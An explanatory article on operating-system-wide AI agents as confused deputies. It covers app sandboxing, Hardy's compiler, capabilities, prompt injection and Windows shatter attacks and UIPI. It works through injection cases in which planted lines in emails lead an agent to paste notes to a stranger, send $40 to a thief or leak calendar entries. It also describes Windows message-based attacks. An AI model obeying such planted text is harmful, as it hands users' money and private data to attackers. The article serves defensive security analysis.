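# Cross-application AI agents as confused deputies, and what they do to app isolation

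## App sandboxes and operating-system-wide agents

An operating system controls what each program may do with the machine's files, devices and network connections. On phones, and partly on desktop computers, it also isolates programs from one another, so a game cannot read the messages in a banking app. In 2026 several companies released AI agents that work across these boundaries. An agent views the screen, moves the pointer and types in one app after another on the user's own computer. Whether the isolation still protects anything while such an agent is running is an access-control question, and most of the terms for discussing it predate the agents.

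### Principals and authority

A principal is an identity to which a system grants permissions, such as a user account or an app. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) describe principals as broad classes of running programs and give a practical reason for the breadth. If a system stores a list of who may open each file, it has to keep those lists current. Programs start and stop by the second, so the lists name people's accounts, which change much less often. The system then treats every program a person starts as that person.

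A principal's authority is wider than its permissions because it includes everything the principal can cause to happen, directly or through other programs. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference in *Paradigm Regained* with an example in which Alice may read a system file that Bob may not. If Alice is allowed to talk to Bob and chooses to send him copies of the text, Bob learns what the file contains without anyone breaking a rule. His authority has grown even though his permissions haven't changed. Working out a principal's authority therefore requires knowing both the permissions and how the programs in between behave, which is harder when one of those programs is a language model.

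Most programs rely on ambient authority, which is authority a program uses automatically because of who it runs as, without naming the permission it is using. For example, a Unix program opens a file for reading by calling `open()` with the file's name. It presents no credential, and the call succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens whenever a person entitled to enter walks up to it.

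Two Unix commands for copying a file show that the access a program needs depends on how it receives its files. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user gives `cp` two file names, and `cp` opens the files itself. Since the user might have typed any names, `cp` needs the power to open every file the user can open. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes only those to `cat`, which could do the job with access to nothing else on the machine. On an ordinary Unix system, as Miller and Shapiro note, `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority.

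### From protecting users to protecting apps

Classic Unix and Windows separated users from each other. That suited a machine shared by many people, but it does little to protect one person from other companies' software on their own laptop. In 2003, Miller and Shapiro illustrated the problem with Solitaire. The game needs to draw its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file, but on Windows, Unix, the Macintosh or PalmOS it could also search its user's email and sell what it found without breaking the system's rules. They blamed the design of these systems, since each was working as specified.

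Phones and web browsers moved the boundary by making each app a principal of its own. An app sandbox is operating-system enforcement that limits an app to its own data and to the permissions that the user or the system has granted it. Android does this partly by assigning each app a separate Unix user number, so the rules originally used to separate people now separate apps. Browsers isolate websites in a similar way, so a script from one site cannot ordinarily read a page from another. In 2012, *User-Driven Access Control*, by Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, listed iOS, Android, Windows Phone, Windows 8 and browsers as platforms that ran each application in isolation with limited privileges.

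Isolation made sharing harder. Roesner and colleagues called it a pressing open problem to let users give an app access to the camera, or to data inside another app, without repeatedly interrupting them. Android uses a fixed list of permissions from which the app's developer chooses, and the user agrees to the choices. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, explains that a fixed list can work because an app generally has a single purpose, so its developer can state in advance what it will need.

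Many desktop programs still run without an app sandbox. Windows has one, the app container, which Microsoft describes as running a program at a low "integrity level", a rank that Windows assigns to programs and resources. Most resources have a medium rank, so the program can reach only a subset of the files and system settings. The container also restricts the program's network connections. Traditional Windows programs, distributed as .EXE or .MSI files, mostly run outside a container. Microsoft's *Windows desktop apps and privacy* says that these programs do not use the Windows permission prompts and that the Windows privacy settings do not control how they access personal data. For most kinds of data, the only sure protection it offers is not to install or use the program.

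This is changing slowly. In 2023 Microsoft previewed a way to run traditional programs in app containers, but each developer has to update the program to adopt it (Microsoft, *Public preview improve Win32 app security via app isolation*, 2023). Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) went further and promised smartphone-style prompts whenever an app tries to access files, the camera or the microphone, introduced in phases and with time for developers to adapt. Six months later, Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is getting a major privacy upgrade* (2026) reported camera and microphone prompts for desktop programs in an experimental build whose release notes did not mention them.

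macOS and Linux both run some programs in sandboxes and others without them. Apple requires a sandbox for programs in the Mac App Store, but software from a developer's own website may run unsandboxed. macOS asks the user before any program records the screen or uses the camera. On Linux, the packaging system Flatpak runs each app in a sandbox with the permissions its packager declared, while a program from the distribution's ordinary packages usually has the full authority of its user.

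The same agent can weaken app isolation more on one machine than on another. On a phone, an agent that can reach into every app crosses boundaries that the system was enforcing. On a Windows PC where the mail program, the text editor and the game already run with the same user's authority, there was less isolation to lose, although the agent may still give outsiders a new way to use that authority.

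### How an agent operates a computer

An operating-system-wide agent is an AI agent that can read the screen of, and send input to, many or all apps on a device. The developer guides Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's *Computer use* set out nearly the same cycle:

1. A program around the model, which developers call the harness, captures the screen as an image. Some harnesses also read the accessibility tree, a structured description of windows, buttons and text that operating systems provide for screen readers.
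2. The harness sends this to the model, together with the user's task and the record of the steps so far.
3. The model chooses an action and returns it as a structured request, for instance a click at certain coordinates or a string to type.
4. The harness carries out the request as synthetic input, meaning clicks, taps or keystrokes that software generates and no person's hand has made.
5. The harness captures the screen again, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions.

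In Anthropic's worked example, the user asks for a picture of a cat on the desktop. After receiving a screenshot, the model requests a left click at coordinates (512, 742) and then a new screenshot. It can also send several actions at once, such as clicking near the top of the screen, typing "pictures of cats", and taking another screenshot. Because a batch can complete a multistep change within one turn, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to run that check before each action in the batch.

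None of these actions specifies an app or a permission. A click specifies a point on the screen, and typed text goes to whatever has the keyboard focus. The app that receives the input can then open its own files or send messages under its own login. As with `open()`, this is ambient authority, but at the level of apps, and the agent gains it from every app it can reach. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the root causes of the attacks it examines: the agents "inherit the ambient permissions of the environment they operate in".

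An assistant that works inside a single app has narrower access. If a mail program includes an assistant that summarizes and drafts messages, the assistant can do roughly as much harm as the program itself, and any sandbox around the program also confines the assistant. It cannot reach the photo library or the password manager, but it can still do considerable harm because a mail program holds a lot of information and can send messages to strangers.

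Several products of late 2026 have that wider reach. In October, GitHub (2026) released a preview that lets its assistant Copilot read, click and type in desktop apps on macOS and Windows, including old software with no programming interface, and carry work from one app to another. On a Mac, the user first grants it the Accessibility and Screen Recording system permissions. Anthropic's model Claude gained the same ability on users' own machines in March, as Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) announced. OpenAI's Codex, which began as a coding tool, can operate any app on a Mac with its own cursor while the user works in other windows, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always-on coding agent that watches your screen*. OpenAI's *Computer Use* lists workflows that span more than one app among the good uses for this feature.

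Copilot and Claude ask for approval before they control an app. Claude also tries a direct connection to a service first, then a browser, and controls the screen only if neither works. App-by-app approval gives users only coarse control because apps differ in what they can reach. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes a warning that appears before a user approves Finder, the Mac's file manager, which can read or write any file. For a terminal, the warning is that approval amounts to letting the agent run system commands, and the software only lets Claude click there.

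Apps also act on one another. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Anthropic's help page for its desktop product, states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications" and gives the example of a link in an email. If Claude clicks the link, it may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it cannot stop the link from opening. Much like Bob with the system file, Claude lacks the permission but still has part of the authority.

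### Prompt injection

All this matters more because an agent doesn't always act only on its user's wishes. Prompt injection is text or images placed in content an agent reads so that the agent treats them as instructions. An attacker can place them in an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or a shared document, and needs no other access to the user's machine. Jones and colleagues point out that a screenshot-based agent can also be attacked through what appears on the screen. A hidden banner or a doctored tooltip reaches the model as pixels and so passes any filter that inspects only text.

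The weakness arises because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the screen as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which it breaks text and images. Older systems also mixed instructions with data, but engineers found mechanical ways to separate them. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and block anything stored there from running as a program. Databases accept "prepared statements", in which the command arrives separately from whatever a visitor typed into a form, so the visitor's text cannot become part of the command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds no equivalent inside a language model. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, but persistent attackers have kept getting past them, and detectors that search for instructions hidden in data have failed against attackers who adapt to them. Based on experience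 rather than proof, the paper conjectures that every defense that relies on the model will have the same weakness.

Refusing all on-screen instructions would not solve the problem either, because users sometimes want an agent to follow a stranger's instructions, such as the installation steps on a program's website. The agent has to work out which of the page's instructions belong to the task, and an attacker will try to write one that seems to belong.

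OpenAI tells developers to treat only direct instructions from the user as permission and everything on the screen as untrusted. It also supplies wording that developers can add to the agent's instructions. But the model receives that wording as more text in the same sequence, and it helps only when the model correctly recognizes who wrote what. OpenAI's description of prompt injection includes interface elements made to look like messages from the user or the system. Anthropic trains its models to resist such attacks and scans screenshots with separate classifiers, which prompt the model to check where a suspicious instruction came from. Anthropic's documentation for the August 2026 version of the tool still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands found in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

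Suppose a user asks an agent to go through the morning's mail and update a spreadsheet, and one message contains an instruction to open the notes app and paste what it finds there into a reply. If the agent complies, the notes go to whoever wrote the email. This can happen even when both apps are properly sandboxed, because neither app opens the other's files and the system allows the agent to make every click and keystroke. The boundary between two apps therefore protects less when one program works on both sides of it and can take instructions from either.

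## The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short paper by the operating-system designer Norm Hardy, which tells what he called a nearly true story about a compiler. An agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email seems to fail in the same way, and many papers on agents use the term. How well it fits depends on who is considered to have made the request.

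### The compiler at Tymshare

Around 1977 Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers started it with the command `RUN (SYSX)FORT` and could add the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about which language features people used and wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. The customer's authority alone did not let the compiler write to that file, so Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to files in the directory where it was stored.

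SYSX also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file went into the directory. The code that wrote the debugging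 output was correct until Tymshare added the license for a different purpose. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Changing the operating system's rules worked no better. Every clause that let programs open more files created holes in programs that had been secure, and every restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Tymshare then added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program choose whether to make a request under its user's authority or its own license. This fixed the compiler, which could now open the debugging file under the user's authority, so the request would fail if the user had named BILL as that file. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the call did not cover other permissions, unrelated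 to files.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and Tymshare, the company that installed it, with no way to keep them apart. Later writers describe the same fault as a split between authority and designation, which means identifying a resource, for instance by giving a file's name. The user supplied the designation, Tymshare supplied the authority to write, and the compiler combined the two only when it asked to open the file. Alan Karp, writing in Miller's mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), gives a definition that he says most people grasp: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else."

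Trimming the compiler's permissions would not have fixed this. If Tymshare had narrowed the license to the statistics file alone, the billing records would have been safe, but a user could still have named (SYSX)STAT and overwritten the statistics. Karp argues more generally that least privilege, the rule that each program gets only the permissions it needs, solves other problems but not this one. The compiler used its access for the wrong purpose, but, as Miller and colleagues point out, it had no access that it shouldn't have had.

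### Capabilities and access lists

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries permission to use it. Tymshare gives the compiler a capability to the statistics file at installation. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability to the file that should receive it. The compiler uses the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output, and it never looks up a file by name. A user who knows that the billing file exists but holds no capability to it therefore cannot make the compiler write debugging output there.

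The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` works similarly, since `cat` receives open files rather than file names. Miller and colleagues consider these references to open files to be almost capabilities.

Most operating systems instead keep an access control list with each file, recording who may use it. Miller and colleagues argue that these lists are not equivalent to capabilities, and call the belief that they are the Equivalence Myth. The two can look equivalent because, in a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, an access list is a column and a set of capabilities is a row. Their main objection is that the references point in opposite directions. An access list sits with the file and refers to users, so a program that needs to use the file must have a separate way to refer to it, such as a name, which carries no permission. A capability points from the program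 to the file, and both identifies the file and grants permission to use it. They call this property "No Designation Without Authority" and conclude that no access-list system can have it.

Removing ambient authority is a weaker fix. If a system required programs to present a key with every request, the compiler could keep one key for statistics and accept another from the user for debugging output. It would be safe as long as it used each key for its purpose. But a program can also try every key it holds until one works, and Miller and colleagues point out that such a program can still become a confused deputy, even though its keys are distinguishable. If the user names BILL as the debugging file, one of the compiler's own keys opens it and the records are lost again.

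According to the abstract of Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (HP Laboratories, 2009), access lists cannot support correct decisions about interactions among more than two principals, because the system does not retain the necessary information as one principal sends a message to the next. At Tymshare, nothing in the compiler's request to the operating system showed that the user, rather than the compiler's own code, had chosen the file.

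*ACLs Don't* traces two attacks on websites to the same error. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile web page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank. In clickjacking, a hostile page lays another site's invisible button over something harmless, so the visitor clicks it unknowingly. Both work because a browser attaches the user's login cookies to its requests whether the user or a page prompted them. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares the browser to Hardy's compiler because the browser acts for the user, with the user's passwords, and also for every website whose page it displays. The most popular defense against request forgery is for the bank to put an unguessable secret in its genuine form and reject any request without it, since a hostile page doesn't know the secret. In effect, the bank stops relying on ambient authority and requires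 something like a capability.

The claim that access lists "cannot" prevent the problem needs qualifying, because individual deputies can be protected. The hat-switching call protected the compiler, and secrets in forms protect websites that otherwise rely on cookies. In both cases, though, a programmer had to see the danger and write the defense into that particular deputy, and the access list itself did not guarantee protection. Another common fix is to have the deputy check whether the requester has the necessary permission. Karp objects that telling a deputy what a requester may access can itself violate a policy or even a law, and mentions HIPAA, the American health-privacy statute. Capabilities do not make every program safe either, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that no security model stops people from writing bad programs.

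### A formal definition, tried on an agent

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines the confused deputy in terms of sets. A privilege is a pair (o, r) of an operation and a resource, such as (write, BILL), and Priv(P) is the set of privileges that a principal P holds. There is a confused deputy when, for some user U, deputy D and privilege (o, r):

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege;
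2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
3. U sends D a request;
4. as a consequence of the request, D executes (o, r).

Hardy's case fits the definition, with (write, BILL) as the privilege. Unfortunately, so does the compiler's ordinary record keeping. Users may not write to the statistics file, but the compiler may, and they cause it to do so by running it. Later in the paper, Gallo narrows the definition by also requiring that the request designate the target and that the requester not be entitled to cause the action. This excludes the record keeping, because the user never named the statistics file. It also excludes ordinary payment services, because a bank's customer has no access to its internal systems but is entitled to cause a payment that uses them.

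For an AI agent, U is most naturally the person who gave it the task. This works well for an agent that runs on a company's server and has its own account. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem this way and gives the example of an employee who asks the agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does for administrative work, so it is a confused deputy if it answers.

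An operating-system-wide agent on a person's own laptop, by contrast, works through that person's screen, files and logins, so Priv(D) contains nothing that Priv(U) lacks, and conditions 1 and 2 cannot both be true. If the user is treated as the requester, an agent that empties the user's bank account by following instructions in an email is therefore not a confused deputy.

The definition fits again if the requester is whoever wrote the text. Suppose a user receives a message about a parcel and asks the agent to reply that Thursday is fine. The message also contains a line saying that, to release the parcel, the agent must open the banking app and send $40 to a certain account. The banking app is already unlocked, and the agent makes the transfer. Call the sender S. The relevant privileges are:

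- Priv(U) = {(read, messages), (reply, messages), (read, bank), (transfer, bank)}
- Priv(D) = the same four, since the agent uses the user's apps
- Priv(S) = {(send, message to the user)}

| Condition, for (transfer, bank) | Requester is the user | Requester is the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Requester lacks the privilege | No | Yes |
| Agent has the privilege | Yes | Yes |
| Requester sends the agent a request | Yes, to reply | Yes, inside the message |
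| The request causes the transfer | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Confused deputy? | No | Yes |

This reading stretches the terms a little. Gallo's principals are entities that a system has authenticated, while the sender may be unknown to the user's laptop. "Request" also has to cover words that merely appeared on the screen. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) accept a similarly broad reading for coding agents, treating the human operator and whatever outside document or tool description the agent last retrieved as Hardy's two masters. The parallel is incomplete, however, because both of the compiler's masters gave it some authority, while the sender of the delivery message only designates the banking app and the user supplies all the authority.

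Gallo's other way to make the definition fit is to keep the user as the requester but count only the privileges that this request carries. When a user asks for something, they select a subset of their privileges, written C₀, and every later step must stay within it. For the delivery reply, C₀ might be {(read, this message), (reply, this message)}. The user holds (transfer, bank), but it is not in C₀, so the transfer is invalid. This version doesn't require anyone to identify an attacker, and a transfer the agent makes by mistake is also invalid.

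Some component has to derive C₀ from a sentence of ordinary English, and the result may be too broad. Suppose the user asks the agent to check the calendar and offer the delivery company a time. C₀ then includes reading the calendar and replying to the message. If a line in the message asks for the whole week's appointments, the agent can send them without leaving C₀. It has private data, a stranger's text and a way to answer the stranger, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Treating the sender as the requester flags this leak, because the sender has no right to read the calendar. But it also flags an honest company's question about which day would suit, because answering it also requires reading a calendar the company can't see. Neither approach can distinguish the leak from the proper reply without some account of what the user meant to disclose.

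Gallo also proves that a permission check cannot separate actions the user requested from actions the agent was tricked into if it considers only whether the agent holds the permission. Suppose the user tells the agent on Monday to send $40 to a courier, and on Tuesday a message tricks it into sending $40 to a thief. A rule that checks only whether the agent holds (transfer, bank) has the same input on both days, so it must give the same answer. To allow the first transfer and block the second, a rule needs information about how each came about. Recording which identity acted is not enough, and with agents of this kind even that information is often missing. Jones and colleagues found that the services an agent uses cannot distinguish its actions from the user's, because both share an identity.

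A log that marked every click as the agent's or the user's would not show whose words had prompted it. Gallo's model assumes unforgeable evidence of what caused each step but leaves open how to produce it. Gallo also concedes that a manipulated program might attribute an action to itself when a request had caused it. Establishing the cause is the hard part with a language model, because it leaves no reliable record of whether the user's sentence or the sender's led to the click.

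### How an agent differs from the compiler

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and find three differences between an agent and the classic confused deputy. One is that an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and are probabilistic. Hardy's compiler would overwrite the file every time it was given the name BILL, so Tymshare could reproduce the fault and confirm a repair. An agent may ignore a planted line in nine runs and obey it in the tenth, so the sender can keep trying. Surapani and colleagues therefore consider a failure rate of a few percent acceptable where only text quality is at stake, but not where the agent can take irreversible actions.

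The compiler had two sources of authority, while an agent may draw on a user, the company that runs it, the software around the model, other agents and outside services. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user allows an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The finance agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential, and the money is sent. The payment service can verify who called it, but it cannot determine that an email started the chain. *ACLs Don't* describes this loss of information, which here happens at each hand-over. On a single laptop the chain may be shorter, but the bank's app and the mail app each check only their own login, and neither has any record of the task.

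The remaining difference is that the attacker's request arrives as content. At Tymshare, the user influenced the debugging file through one argument, a file name, and a careful programmer could at least find the lines of code that used it. An agent has no such fixed place for a stranger's input, because any sentence it reads might act as a request. So might a misleading button, or a window that changes just before a click.

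### Confused about authority, or deceived?

Hardy's compiler was confused only in a narrow sense. Its code had separate steps for writing statistics and debugging output, so its programmers knew whose authority each step should use, but they had no way to tell the operating system. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of web pages that cause agents to leak data, argues that the uncertainty in an agent is about what the principal intended, rather than which principal the deputy serves, as in the traditional case. This is because the agent cannot reliably tell a user's request to fetch a page from instructions inside the page. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) likewise describes a properly authorized agent that uses its authority in a way nobody intended.

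The delivery message could succeed in two ways. The agent might mistake the planted line for an order from the user. Or it might correctly attribute the line to the delivery company but believe the false claim that a fee is due. Since the user wants the parcel, paying the fee would then seem to be part of the job. This second case is ordinary fraud, which also works on people. Better labeling of who wrote what would help in the first case but do little in the second.

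Surapani and colleagues argue that the right defense against prompt injection depends on the diagnosis. If the problem is a failure to understand language, the remedy is a better classifier, and defenders enter an arms race with no guarantee of security. If it is a confused-deputy problem, the remedy is to structure the system so that untrusted text cannot cause a consequential action without an independent check against what the user delegated. The test is whether the source of the text has enough authority for the action, regardless of whether the text looks malicious. One of their rules is that an agent that has read untrusted content needs fresh authorization before it writes anything. They still want models trained to resist injection, as a first filter.

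Under that rule, an agent that answers mail would need a new authorization for nearly every reply, because its whole task is to read strangers' messages and reply to them. If that meant asking the user each time, there would be too many confirmations, and Surapani and colleagues themselves point out that people who face too many start to approve them mechanically.

Capabilities do not solve the problem on their own, because the deputy must still keep track of what each one is for. Miller and colleagues say that a program must maintain the association between each authority and its purpose. A compiler's programmer can do this once, in code, but a model that holds capabilities to both the message and the bank has to infer at every step which one the task calls for, from text that an attacker may have written. Replacing the user's login with a set of capabilities would therefore change little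 if the model received all of them at once. Something outside the model has to choose which ones it gets for each task, as capability-style designs for agents try to do.

If the agent holds only a capability to reply to the delivery message, neither a false order nor a convincing lie can make it send money, so it hardly matters what we call the agent's mistake. The distinction matters when the task includes paying. Suppose the user had asked the agent to sort out the delivery and pay whatever was due. The agent would then have the authority to pay as part of the task and would use it for the purpose the user intended, but the $40 could still go to a thief. To prevent that loss, someone has to check that the payment is really due, for example by looking up the parcel on the delivery company's own website.

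## Windows: shatter attacks and window privilege isolation

Programs on the Windows desktop could click buttons in each other's windows long before AI agents existed. Until 2007, Windows did little to stop them. The limit Microsoft added that year only protects more privileged programs from less privileged ones, so it doesn't stop an agent from clicking through a user's everyday apps.

### Window messages

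A Windows program waits for the system to deliver clicks and keystrokes as messages, a process described in Microsoft's *About Messages and Message Queues*. When a user clicks, the mouse driver turns the click into a message and places it in a system-wide queue. Windows works out which window the click belongs to and moves the message to a queue belonging to the program that created the window. The program retrieves the message, and Windows passes it to the window procedure, a function that decides how the window responds.

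A message contains a handle that identifies the receiving window, a number for the message type, and two values whose meaning depends on the type, but nothing that identifies the sender.

Programs also send messages. A program might use one to fill in a text field in its own dialog box, or to tell every open window that the clock has changed. The original design let any window send any message to any other. *Win32 Message Vulnerabilities Redux* (Lavery, 2003) attributes this to the system's age, since it was designed before security on personal computers was a serious concern. The receiving window could not tell a real mouse click from one faked by another program.

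A program can also simulate input by calling `SendInput`, which does not address a particular window. According to Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010), the function feeds events into the mechanism that the keyboard and mouse drivers use, and higher layers of Windows route them from there. This makes it a convenient way for an agent to generate the synthetic input it needs.

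### Paget's attack and Microsoft's replies

A program gains no privileges by sending messages to another with the same privileges. The danger came from programs that had far more authority than the user but opened windows on the user's desktop. Some virus scanners, for example, ran under LocalSystem, an account with almost no restrictions.

In August 2002, the security researcher Chris Paget published the shatter attack, a way for an ordinary program to take over a privileged one. The ordinary program could place data in the privileged program's memory by sending text to one of its input fields. It could then send WM_TIMER, a message that normally announces that a timer has run out and can carry the address of a function to run in response. The privileged program did not check whether it had ever set such a timer, so it could be made to run the attacker's code. Paget (2002), in *Exploiting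 the Win32 API*, wrote that the flaws dated from 1993 and that no patch could fix them because they were part of the design.

Microsoft agreed that the attack worked but not that Windows was at fault. Its *Information About Reported Architectural Flaw in Windows* (2002), published that September, blamed the privileged background programs, called services, that had opened windows where users could reach them. "By design, all services within the interactive desktop are peers", it explained, so each effectively has the privileges of the most powerful one there. Microsoft had documented the issue since 1994 and advised developers to limit the privileges of such services. Microsoft also admitted that a few of its own services ran with too many privileges.

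Three months later Microsoft released a patch and revised its position. With the patch, Windows runs a function named in a WM_TIMER message only if the receiving program has registered that function. Microsoft's *Flaw in Windows WM_TIMER Message Handling Could Enable Privilege Elevation* (2002) now said that a privileged program could safely share a desktop with others if it vetted every request, and that the timer flaw had undermined even careful vetting.

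It is hard for a program to vet a request that doesn't show who made it. In July 2003, Lavery demonstrated that another message carrying a function's address still let an attacker take control of two personal firewalls, a virus scanner and a remote-control program. He also found that Paget's other examples did not work as described, and he mostly blamed the developers of privileged programs. But he thought the most effective defense was to include source information in each message, because without it a program could filter out only the obviously dangerous ones.

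An attacker did not always need to inject code. In the talk *Click Next to Continue*, Paget showed a program that found Norton Antivirus's window and sent it the message that its Disable button would have produced. The antivirus program then turned itself off. It was a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. Checking function addresses would not prevent this, because the program is supposed to act on that message. Paget concluded that any security measure based on the graphical interface was "trivially breakable". He suggested that Windows label messages with their source, but doubted that the system kept track of the source.

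### The Hewlett-Packard proposal

In 2005 three Hewlett-Packard researchers, Close, Karp and Stiegler, looked for a way to block the whole family of attacks while keeping Windows usable. Their paper, *Shatter-proofing Windows*, begins with Microsoft's suggestion of keeping programs with different privileges on different desktops. Windows can hold several desktops but shows only one at a time. The researchers opened three windows on a second desktop and ran a test program on the first. The program needed no special privileges to switch itself to the second desktop and minimize all three windows.

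Windows groups desktops into window stations, which do separate programs properly. But only one station can use the screen, keyboard and mouse, so a user could not interact with programs in the others. Separate login sessions would have avoided this, but they required the server edition of Windows, which cost $1,000, compared with $300 for Windows XP Professional. Many companies had also tested their software only on the desktop edition. Virtual machines isolated programs thoroughly, but VMware cost almost $200, and each running virtual machine needed at least 128 MB of memory, too much for a standard PC to run many.

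These options also all put programs into separate environments, which is a drawback because many people like to have overlapping windows on one screen. Software could copy a picture of each window onto a common desktop and forward clicks back to the original, but Close and colleagues expected this to take major effort and to be slower and less convenient.

The researchers settled on the job object, a Windows feature for controlling a group of running programs. Once Windows has assigned a program to a job, the program cannot leave it. One optional restriction stops programs in a job from using handles to windows outside it. When the researchers ran the shatter attack under this restriction, the attacking program could still find its target's window, but its message to change a text field failed.

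Under the restriction, users could drag items only between windows in the same job, and programs inside a job could paste pictures but not text. More seriously, messages broadcast to all windows still reached windows outside the job, although Microsoft's documentation said they would not. When a test program in a restricted job told every window to close, every window on the screen closed. The researchers reported this to Microsoft, which passed it on as a bug but replied that it did not appear to be a security vulnerability.

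The researchers planned to sort programs into jobs by privilege level, but the mechanism didn't require that. If Windows had put every app in its own job, the restriction could have stopped equally privileged apps from sending each other messages. It would also have stopped much legitimate automation, including any agent that relied on those messages.

### User Interface Privilege Isolation

Microsoft chose to separate programs by rank. Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, gave every running program an integrity level, the rank mentioned earlier in connection with app containers. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* lists the levels and their numerical values:

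| Level | Value | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | 0x0000 | Anonymous logins |
| Low | 0x1000 | Internet Explorer in its protected mode |
| Medium | 0x2000 | Almost every program a user starts |
| High | 0x3000 | Programs running as administrator |
| System | 0x4000 | Windows services |

User Interface Privilege Isolation, or UIPI, applies these levels to windows. For someone with an administrator's account, it works as follows:

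1. At login, Windows creates two access tokens, which are records of what a program may do. One has ordinary rights and a Medium level, and the other has administrator rights and a High level.
2. Programs normally start with the Medium token. If one needs administrator rights, Windows asks the user to consent and then starts it with the High token. This arrangement is User Account Control, or UAC.
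3. When a program first uses the graphics system, Windows reads the level from its token and applies it to all the program's windows.
4. When one program sends a message to another's window, Windows compares their levels. It delivers the message if the receiver's level is equal or lower, and otherwise drops it unless it belongs to a small permitted set.

A Medium program therefore cannot change the text in a High program's window or press its buttons. It also cannot load its own code into the High program or install hooks, which let one program intercept another's messages. UIPI restricts `SendInput` in the same way, and Microsoft's documentation warns that when it blocks a call, neither the return value nor the error code indicates that UIPI was the cause. When UIPI blocks an ordinary message, the sender may even get a result indicating success.

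Vista also moved services off the user's desktop, which removed the targets of the original shatter attack. UIPI has gaps. A Medium program can generally still read text from a High program's window, and programs at all levels share one clipboard. A less privileged program can also paint over a more privileged one's window, because the Windows graphics system doesn't control which program draws where. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* acknowledges that there is no strict boundary between Medium and High, since both kinds of program use the same user's files and settings.

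UIPI does not protect programs at the same level from each other. In *A11y Attacks* (2014), Jang, Song and colleagues tested what this allowed on Windows 8.1. Windows hides passwords behind dots and does not let other programs copy them, but it had recently added an eye-shaped button that reveals the password so the user can check it for typing errors. The researchers' test malware, running at Medium, clicked the button and took a screenshot. The password field could not distinguish a synthetic click from a real one, and UIPI did not block the click because both programs ran at the same level.

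### The exemption for screen readers

UIPI prevented screen readers and other assistive software from properly reading or operating programs running as administrator, because assistive software normally runs at Medium integrity. A blind administrator would have been unable to use some of the computer's most important settings. Microsoft solved this with UI Access, a flag in a program's token that exempts the program from most of UIPI. A program with the flag can send synthetic input to windows at higher levels and read keystrokes meant for them.

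Windows grants the flag only if the program meets three conditions:

- Its manifest, a description built into the program file, requests UI Access.
- It has a digital signature that leads back to a certificate authority the computer trusts.
- It is stored in a folder that only administrators can change, such as Program Files. An administrator can switch this condition off.

In Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program* (2012), the Windows engineer Raymond Chen explains why a request alone is not enough. If it were, all malware would make the request, wait for the user to open a command prompt as administrator, and then type arbitrary commands into it. A signature identifies the developer and lets the certificate authority revoke the certificate later. The protected folder prevents an attacker from placing a rogue code library beside the program for it to load.

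Windows shows no consent prompt when it starts such a program, because the user may need the program to answer prompts. If the user has an administrator's account, the program also runs at High, even though the user is working with ordinary rights. At High it can load code into administrator programs as well as click in them, because UIPI no longer stops it.

This became a problem for Administrator Protection, a recent Windows feature meant to turn UAC into a real security boundary. It runs administrator programs under a separate, hidden account, so that malware in the user's own account cannot tamper with those programs' files and settings. In February 2026, James Forshaw of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, reported finding nine ways around the feature, five of which came from UI Access. Microsoft has fixed all nine.

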